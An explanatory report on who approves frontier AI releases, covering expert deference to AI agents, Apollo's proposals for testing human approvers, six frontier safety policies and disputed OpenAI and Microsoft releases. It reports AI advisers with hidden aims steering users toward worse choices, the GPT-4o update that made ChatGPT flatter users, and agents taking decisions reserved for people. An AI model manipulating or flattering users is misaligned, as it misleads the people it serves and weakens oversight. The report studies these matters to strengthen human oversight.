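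Federal law required Theranos, the American company that falsely claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood, to have a qualified laboratory director. Adam Rosendorff, who held the post from 2013, testified that he had raised concerns about the tests' accuracy and asked the company to delay their public launch. He left in November 2014. Theranos then appointed Sunil Dhawan, who was the dermatologist of the company's president, Ramesh Balwani. At the 2021 trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, Dhawan testified that he spent about five to ten hours in total on the job over several months. A co-director from the same period testified that she approved documents electronically and never went to the laboratory.

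Theranos could therefore show an inspector a qualified director and signed procedures. The rules at the time required a director to be available for consultation but did not set a minimum number of visits. Since December 2024 they have required at least one visit every six months, a requirement that a director as detached as Dhawan could still meet.

Rosendorff's experience complicates Meyer and Rowan's account, because a post that a company creates to satisfy outsiders can become real if the person in it insists on doing the job. But Theranos launched despite his concerns, and after he left, the company could replace him with someone less demanding. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named decision-maker to be someone the company cannot replace in order to erase the trail. A board could apply this by interviewing anyone who leaves such a post and asking the successor to respond in writing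 to any unresolved concerns.

The most direct way to test whether an approval is a formality is to withhold it. At Theranos, an inspector could have asked what would stop if Dhawan didn't sign. An AI developer's safety committee could delay its approval of a minor update by a day without warning anyone. If the update went out on schedule, the committee's approval was a formality. A less disruptive test is to use existing records to compare the time of each approval with the time staff began the release. If approval regularly comes after the work has started, it cannot be controlling that work.

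### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming this person protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received power, not its position. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had made serious mistakes, and focused less on the people who had designed and approved the panel. Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot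 disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They stalled the plane, and many accounts focused on their errors.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road and streaming a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The federal accident investigators also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers ineffectively. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Whoever approved that change made it easier for a distracted driver to go unnoticed, but has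 not been publicly named.

An operator sometimes does deserve much of the blame. Vasquez, for example, had one main task and wasn't doing it. The idea of a crumple zone also comes from a few well-known accidents, which cannot show how often people blame the wrong person. Experiments give it some support. In one by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants blamed the driver more than the automated car for imaginary crashes in which both had made mistakes. Powerful people may also use the idea as an excuse. Ines Okafor, who overruled a tester and launched Calder's payment agent, had the information and the authority to wait, so she could not reasonably call herself a crumple zone. The engineer on call would have a better claim, because he could have switched the agent off only if someone had told him about the fraud.

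Legal scholars have proposed ways to tell real approval from a formality. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises an argument, based on a comparison of Spanish and French law, that a signature should not be enough to establish fault. On this view, a court should ask whether the person had a real ability to control the process, including access to the relevant information, and whether she used that ability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar condition, called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour lead back to someone who understood it and could influence it.

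A company can apply these ideas before anything goes wrong by noting, next to each name in an approval record, what that person can see, what they can stop and how quickly they can stop it. If the entries are blank for someone who would probably take the blame, the company has made that person a crumple zone. After an incident, a reviewer could compare the penalties with these entries and check whether the people with the most control received the lightest penalties.

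### Why people avoid writing things down

A written warning can become evidence. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. English courts have a similar process called disclosure. If Calder's customer sued, her lawyer could probably obtain the tester's objection and Okafor's reply, and could use them to argue that Calder knew of the danger. An executive who anticipates this may prefer to discuss a risk by telephone.

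Legal privilege is the main exception. It lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret if their purpose is to get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so Calder could withhold its request for advice about the fraud test but not the fact that Heron paid four fake invoices. Privilege can also protect documents prepared for a lawsuit, but in England only if litigation was their dominant purpose. The House of Lords settled this in 1979, when the widow of a man killed in a railway collision asked for the British Railways Board's internal accident report. The board had written it both to improve safety and to prepare for a claim. The widow got the report because the safety purpose was at least as important.

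This gives companies a reason to involve lawyers early and write less down. The clearest recent evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. For years, Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default, and it trained employees to avoid certain phrases and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. He did not sanction the company for it, because sanctions would not have changed his conclusion that it had broken the law. Nobody has shown that AI developers treat safety objections in the same way, and unwritten warnings are hard to count.

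British bank executives also have the opposite incentive, to keep notes, because notes can help show that they took reasonable steps. Together, the two incentives may produce a record that includes many reassuring statements and omits the doubts.

Aviation separates candid reporting from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and other staff have been able to report unsafe situations to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences, may not use the reports against them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If someone reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Courts may not admit accident investigators' reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

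American medicine has a similar arrangement. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, and those analyses are privileged in most proceedings. The privilege does not cover the patient's chart, so a hospital cannot hide a mistake in treatment by also reporting it to the organisation.

An AI developer could divide its records the same way. The approval record, including objections raised before the decision, would remain available to courts and regulators, as the chart does. Staff could separately send candid accounts of near misses to a protected outside body. Legislators would have to create the privilege that protects those accounts in court, because a company's promise of confidentiality does not bind a judge. They would also have to prevent companies from moving ordinary warnings into the protected channel.

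An organisation could test whether staff avoid putting things in writing by asking them anonymously how many serious concerns they raised about releases in the past year, then comparing the total with the number in its decision log. If staff remember raising 40 and the log contains three, many were probably never recorded. The organisation could also check how many messages marked as privileged ask for legal advice.

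### When AI prepares the decision

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the staff who prepare a decision can take real authority from the person who approves it. AI agents now do much of this preparation, including analysing data and drafting recommendations. An agent that works quickly and is usually right gives the approver even less reason to study the options herself.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how far experts defer to an agent when a question has more than one reasonable answer. Fifty professionals experienced in estimating cause and effect from data each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their task was to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they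 faced.

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

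On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the coin flip would have produced about 50 per cent. On the final recommendation, the agent's preference moved people's choices by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that the choice of measure and method had already strongly influenced the recommendation.

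If the participants' explanations had been approval records, they would have looked thorough and independent, and would have misled anyone who read them later. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also reports that participants who had already taken a position switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. In 39 per cent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

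The result does not show that the experts decided badly, since both options were always defensible. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Still, agents favour some options even without a hidden instruction. When the researchers gave the agent no side to argue, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Approvers at several companies could therefore appear to confirm one another's conclusions when they had all followed the same model.

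People also follow AI advice that is bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about ordinary choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden aim to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds of a participant preferring that option roughly five- to eightfold, and most participants still called them helpful.

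Professionals may not notice even when an AI system becomes useless. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports on a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI assistant. As the researchers reduced the assistant's accuracy in steps from 90 per cent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the assistant had got worse. Requiring some physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for keeping people independent, did not help. In the last stage, these physicians scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small, 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Even so, a company may not solve the problem by asking its approver to write down her opinion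 before reading the agent's.

The opposite case, in which the AI is better than the approver, may be harder to manage, because an approver who keeps agreeing with the AI gets little practice at disagreeing. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarises an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith. He accepts that deferring to such a machine is often rational in each instance, but argues that years of deference may erode the judgement a person would need to control it.

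Frequent approval requests make this worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let their agents do, a quarter of survey respondents said their attention to the agent was limited or had declined. Repeated permission requests can become tiresome, and one interviewee thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one. Asking people for more approvals may therefore leave them with less attention for the important ones.

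### Apollo's proposals for testing human approval

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has proposed ways to check whether people at frontier developers still decide what they formally approve. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean that a company gradually delegates its AI research, including the decisions, to its own AI agents. They find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but expect that companies may soon begin to delegate these too. People also see little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. An approver who relies on a summary of that activity relies mostly on what other AI systems selected.

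Apollo wants each company to disclose which decisions it reserves for people. Its examples include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. A public list would be easy to produce, and without one outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had broken its own rule. But a list would only assign formal authority, which Kilminster also had.

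Apollo suggests testing whether approvers have real authority by planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit and counting how many the approvers reject. Other fields already use similar tests. Airport screeners in the United States see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples for which only the test's organisers know the correct results. As far as Pistillo and colleagues know, no AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers, although Apollo has run similar ones on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors. Apollo could expect more work if its proposal became a standard, though the proposal may still be a good one.

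A nervous approver could reject every planted flaw by rejecting everything, so the company should also count how many sound proposals she rejects. Suppose one approver rejects nine of ten flawed proposals and one of ten sound ones, while another rejects nine of ten of both kinds. Both catch 90 per cent of the flaws, but only the first can tell good proposals from bad. A rate based on only a few tests is also imprecise. If an approver catches eight of ten flaws, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. A company makes few major release decisions in a year, so it would have to rely partly on rehearsals, and people who suspect a test tend to look harder. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice. Someone would also have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted proposal that was approved.

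Apollo's last proposal for approvals is that companies disclose every instance in which an agent made a decision reserved for a person. A company can disclose only the instances it notices. A decision log could help, because staff could check each deployment, and each change to the agents' oversight, against the approvals in the log and treat any that lacked a person's approval as a possible breach. This check would miss cases in which a person approved the agent's choice without considering it, and for those the company would still need the planted proposals.

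## Who approves frontier model releases under company policies

Most frontier developers publish a policy that assigns at least some release decisions to an executive or a committee. Anthropic published the first of these frontier safety frameworks in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, other companies promised to write their own. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They began as voluntary commitments, but some laws now require them.

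### Six policies compared

The table covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these policies often, so each row applies only to the version listed.

| Company and edition | Who prepares the evidence and recommends | Who decides | Who can object or override | What the board sees | Promised record |
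|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts draft a Risk Report; colleagues comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report breaches; in one case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | The report, the decision and internal comments, after approval | Public Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
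| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a delegate | Staff can raise concerns; the board can reverse a decision | A board committee can review decisions and demand information | The group's decision and reasoning, kept inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Staff test the model and write a safety case | Whichever corporate governance body is appropriate | No specific procedure | No specific role | Safety case |
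| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff assess the model before and after safeguards, and recommend | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff can report concerns anonymously | General oversight | Assessments and recommendation |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | No specific procedure | No specific role | Assessment of residual risk |
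| xAI (August 2025) | Staff test the model; xAI intends to appoint an owner for each main risk | Not specified | Staff have whistleblower protections | Not specified | None for individual approvals |

Every company that specifies a decision-maker names an office or a group, not a person. This is sensible in a policy that has to keep working when staff change, but an investigator also needs a dated record of who held the office. She would need to find only two names at Anthropic, but at Meta she would first have to find out who was on the leadership team and whether they had all agreed.

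### Anthropic's capability reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included the post of Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The officer is a staff member who makes sure the company carries out the policy. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish in October 2024, AI Productivity reported.

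That month Anthropic adopted the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which introduced the Capability Report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the procedure in full. Anthropic had to test a model comprehensively if it was notably more capable than the last one tested that way, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Staff then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was still well short of certain dangerous capabilities, and made recommendations about deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the argument was good enough and settled any questions about deployment.

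If they decided to go ahead, they had to send the report, their decision and any comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, set up to appoint a growing share of the company's board. The policy did not require the board or the Trust to approve the release, although *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, lists the board among those who sign off a Capability Report. Directors who were only told of a decision could question it, but they could not stop it by withholding approval.

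Anthropic generally sought comments on the report and the two executives' conclusions after the decision, to improve its methods for next time. The exception was "high-stakes issues," on which the executives would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. An investigator who found a critical comment in the file would therefore have to check its date before concluding that the executives had overruled it.

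### From capability reports to Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this procedure. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It had revised the policy four times by July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
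|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capability Report after a comprehensive test | Periodic Risk Report on many models | The same, describing the position up to 30 days earlier |
| When the board and Trust learn of the decision | Before the company proceeds | Promptly after approval | Promptly after approval |
| Internal criticism | Usually after the decision | "Separate internal reviewers", before approval | "Comprehensive internal feedback", before approval |
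| Staff who see the report | Some see a minimally redacted version | All with regular clearance see the full version | At least 200 see the full version |
| Choice of external reviewers | No equivalent procedure | Anthropic, after consulting the board and Trust | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, and they also decide on any deployment or development plans that depend on the report. The officer separately approves "relevant" deployment decisions, so Anthropic still approves particular models, but it no longer promises a full report for each one.

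Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 3 March that describes its models as of 1 February. A model launched on 2 February that is no more capable than the company's existing ones could be on sale for seven months before a Risk Report covers it, because the next report is not due until 3 September. If the new model were significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company would have to publish a separate analysis at launch. For a significantly riskier internal model, it would have to publish one within 30 days of recognising the risk. Anthropic judges what counts as significant in both cases.

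Internal criticism now comes before the decision, which is an improvement, but Anthropic no longer promises that separate reviewers will provide it. The company says its changes to the feedback wording are mostly clarification. Under the current wording, Anthropic could ask a separate team for criticism or collect comments from the authors' closest colleagues.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Wider approval makes sense here because almost any developer could use the argument to justify almost any release. But the policy also makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls on its interpretation, so the officer could end up deciding whether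 the argument's role is major enough to require approval from the board and the Trust.

### What the Trust can do

Under changes Anthropic made on 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should have reasons to be candid.

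The Trust's new powers do not let it hold up a release during a review. After the two executives approve the report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the Trust, then sends it to reviewers within a week. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive up to 37 days after the board gets the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this. Until then, a review will usually come too late to affect the original approval, though it can help reverse that approval or influence the next decision.

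Anthropic must get an external review, even if the Trust does not request one, when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic calls a model highly capable when it dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of its policy. If this means a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, the next heavily redacted Risk Report will require external review.

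Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can send it to a board member. The company must document each report and its findings, update the board every quarter and protect people from retaliation. This procedure covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who strongly objects to a release that follows the policy could comment on the Risk Report, but the policy does not require the executives to answer her in writing.

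### Temporary approvals and records of development

In a roadmap goal now archived in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, let staff use a new model temporarily before the company had finished the alignment audit, which checks whether the model is safe. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval "within a reasonable period of time".

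A temporary approval can be justified, because staff may need to use a model to find out how it behaves. But without a fixed end date it can last longer than intended, as JPMorgan's approval of its spreadsheet model did. The officer could put an expiry date in the first approval, so that staff would lose access unless the officer approved the model again.

Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October 2026 while it reconsidered its aims for alignment. In its notice, the company explained what happened to the goal's main parts but did not mention temporary approvals, so it is unclear whether the same rule still applies. The current policy does require Risk Reports to review certain internal deployments made since the previous report, including how the company made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable. This is the policy's closest rule to the retrospective review of individual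 decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, although Anthropic would be reviewing itself.

A separate goal in the roadmap covers much broader records. Anthropic (2026) wants to keep complete records of its most important development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In the October edition of the roadmap, the goal was still open, with a target date of 1 January 2027.

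Such records could show when an engineer changed a model's training data, or that staff started using a model before anyone had approved it. They would be closer to a system log than a decision log. If the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a model over a colleague's objection, the central record might contain the command that made the model available but not the officer's reason, unless somebody had written it down. Anthropic could link these commands to the decisions behind them by requiring each command to cite an approval.

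The approval would also need to identify which version of the policy was in force, because Anthropic had five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An investigator examining a decision from March would have to apply version 3.0, under which separate internal reviewers should have commented on the Risk Report. She could find that version easily, since Anthropic keeps old versions online and marks what changed in most updates.

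### OpenAI's advisory group, chief executive and board

OpenAI separates the people who recommend a release from the person who decides. Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, a model goes through the following steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI systems. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
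2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, considers whether the model has reached a threshold such as "High". It can also ask for more research.
3. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections they propose and the evidence that these work.
4. The group considers whether the protections reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It can recommend deployment, request more evidence or call for stronger protections.
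5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require more information. The board can reverse the decision.

In the fifth step, one person makes the decision and accepts the risk, much like the authorising official in an American government agency. If a release caused serious harm, OpenAI's chief executive could not easily say that he had only passed on the advisory group's conclusion. But he can designate someone else to decide, so the record of each release has to show whether he did.

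OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, and the company's leadership appoints its members. The group could still have a lot of influence, because a chief executive who ignored a clear written warning from his own experts would be in a difficult position if the warning proved right. But OpenAI does not publish how many releases it has delayed or changed because of the group's advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group influences decisions or mostly confirms what the leadership already wants.

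The board's power to reverse a decision also depends on what it is told. OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. The framework does not explicitly require the chief executive to tell the committee whenever he rejects the group's advice. A rule could require that the committee receive the group's recommendation and his reply before any launch on which they disagree. Otherwise, the board could know little about the group's objections, just as the officials who approved the Challenger launch knew little about the objections to it.

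OpenAI promises to document the reports that the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on sensitive information. OpenAI does not promise to document the chief executive's reasons or how each member of the group voted. If the group split four to three, an employee who read the summary might learn only that the group had recommended deployment.

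### Which decisions the policies cover

All the policies cover the public release of a company's most capable models, but they differ more on internal use. OpenAI's policy covers significant agents that only its own staff use if those agents substantially extend what its systems can do. Google DeepMind extended its safety cases in September 2025 to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. They must also cover models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

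Company policies usually apply to an update only if it makes the model more dangerous in one of the ways the policy covers. OpenAI's framework applies to an update that increases capability by an unexpectedly large amount. It also applies when the company changes how people can use an existing model, for example by publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer apply. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and flattery was not one of the three areas in the framework. The advisory group could therefore have followed its procedure without considering the problem that forced OpenAI to withdraw the update.

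The approval procedures in all six policies don't cover individual test runs. The companies have security rules for tests, but if one of them had run AISI's hacking exercise, its approval procedure would not have identified who gave the agents internet access. A developer could require a short approval record, naming the approver and the permitted targets, for any test that connects a frontier model to the open internet.

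### What companies publish about a particular release

Frontier developers do not appear to publish both the name of the person who approved a release and the objections that person overruled. None of the six policies requires them to.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold. The card does not identify the members who took part or say whether any disagreed, and the chief executive or his delegate, rather than the group, makes the final decision.

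Anthropic also tends to publish its conclusions in the company's name. In February 2026 it wrote that "our determination" was that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Readers who knew the policy could work out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the determination, but not whether the two had found it easy or whether their staff agreed. Knowing who reached a conclusion is more important when it depends on judgement instead of a test score.

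Outsiders' disagreement is easier to find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising the argument, not finding that the risk was high. Its review gives the public a specific objection to compare with Anthropic's reasoning. Comments from Anthropic's own staff, who know the models better, go to the board and the Trust but need not become public.

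Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lays out much of the company's reasoning without identifying the people behind it. One section covers the review that takes place before internal deployment, and in another, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed that it did not plan to release an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one.

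Companies seldom tell the public about models they hold back. A decision log should record those decisions as well as approvals. An entry for Model 2 would ideally show who decided against its release, whether safety was the main reason, and what would have to change before anyone reconsidered. Any internal use of the model would need separate approval.

### Ratings of the policies

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The governance criteria included having an owner for each main risk and a set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing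 practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

That last figure suggests that companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's practices, and that even the best current practices fall well short of the researchers' standard. The overall scores are less informative about approval, because most of the criteria concern other things. A company could gain points for describing its tests in detail without making clear who decides what to do about the results.

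METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also updated in 2025, quotes the companies' clauses side by side without scoring them. Its section on accountability shows that some companies specify who decides and what goes to the board, while others describe only a general process. Readers can weigh the differences themselves, though they may find it harder to say which policy is better overall.

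Both comparisons rely mainly on what companies have written. xAI's intention to appoint an owner for each main risk is a good policy, and a rater should give it credit. But the rater cannot tell from the text whether xAI has appointed those people, whether they know about their duties or whether they can delay a launch. By contrast, Microsoft's framework might look vague because it lets executive officers delegate approval, even if the company keeps excellent records of every delegation.

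Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found problems that no one could have spotted by reading the policy itself. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers will check whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. They could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a Risk Report without asking whether either had read the comments that came with it.

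## Frontier releases and changes whose approval was disputed

Outsiders usually learn how a company approved a release only after something has gone wrong and employees, journalists or lawyers reveal the details. The known disputes are therefore weak evidence about ordinary approvals, which may be much more careful. The evidence in these disputes also varies widely in strength. A complaint in a lawsuit contains one side's untested allegations. Witnesses testify under oath, but they can be mistaken or have a grudge. The strongest evidence is a company's admission against its own interest.

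### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that models with certain levels of capability would trigger a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had reviewed it. When a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After looking into it further, Microsoft admitted that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved it only later.

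Other parts of the story remain allegations. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation, according to which Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly failed to tell his directors about it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

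Microsoft does not appear to have said who approved the test. Its 2023 statement that it had put GPT-4 through the joint review was accurate, but it did not rule out a test that began before the review. A dated record would show which version the Indian users received and who let the test start. It might also show whether that person had ignored the safety board or had believed a small test did not count as a release.

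The journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman recounts that in late 2022 he told directors the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, which showed that the safety board had approved only one.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute is about what Altman told colleagues beforehand. In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023. According to AI Directory, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board, and that this was false. Tasha McCauley, a former director, gave similar testimony and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In Hagey's account, Murati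 checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

Murati has since founded a rival AI company, which gives her some reason to criticise Altman. But she was under oath, and Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she had supported his return in 2023 because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the broader claim that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert witness about this, and the expert replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer is not evidence that they were. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her doesn't establish that the model was released without a safety review either.

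Altman also testified, and Musk's lawyers used the accounts of Murati and other former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). Because Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business, the verdict did not settle whether anyone in the legal team had exempted GPT-4 Turbo.

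A dated line from a lawyer could have settled whether the release needed a review. A decision that no review is necessary needs a record at least as much as an approval does, though companies tend to think of approval records as being for releases that go through one. American government agencies already have to give written reasons when they waive a safeguard for high-impact AI. If OpenAI had had a similar rule, Murati could have looked up the exemption instead of comparing what two colleagues told her.

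### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has admitted most of the important facts about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including that it was wrong to launch the update despite testers' doubts. Nobody seems to allege that staff skipped a required approval, so critics fault the approval process itself.

According to OpenAI, the tests that could block a launch at the time were mainly those for direct harm from malicious users. Staff also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. Experts tried out each model by hand in what colleagues informally called "vibe checks". Their doubts had no formal standing, so whoever approved the update could set them aside without breaking a rule.

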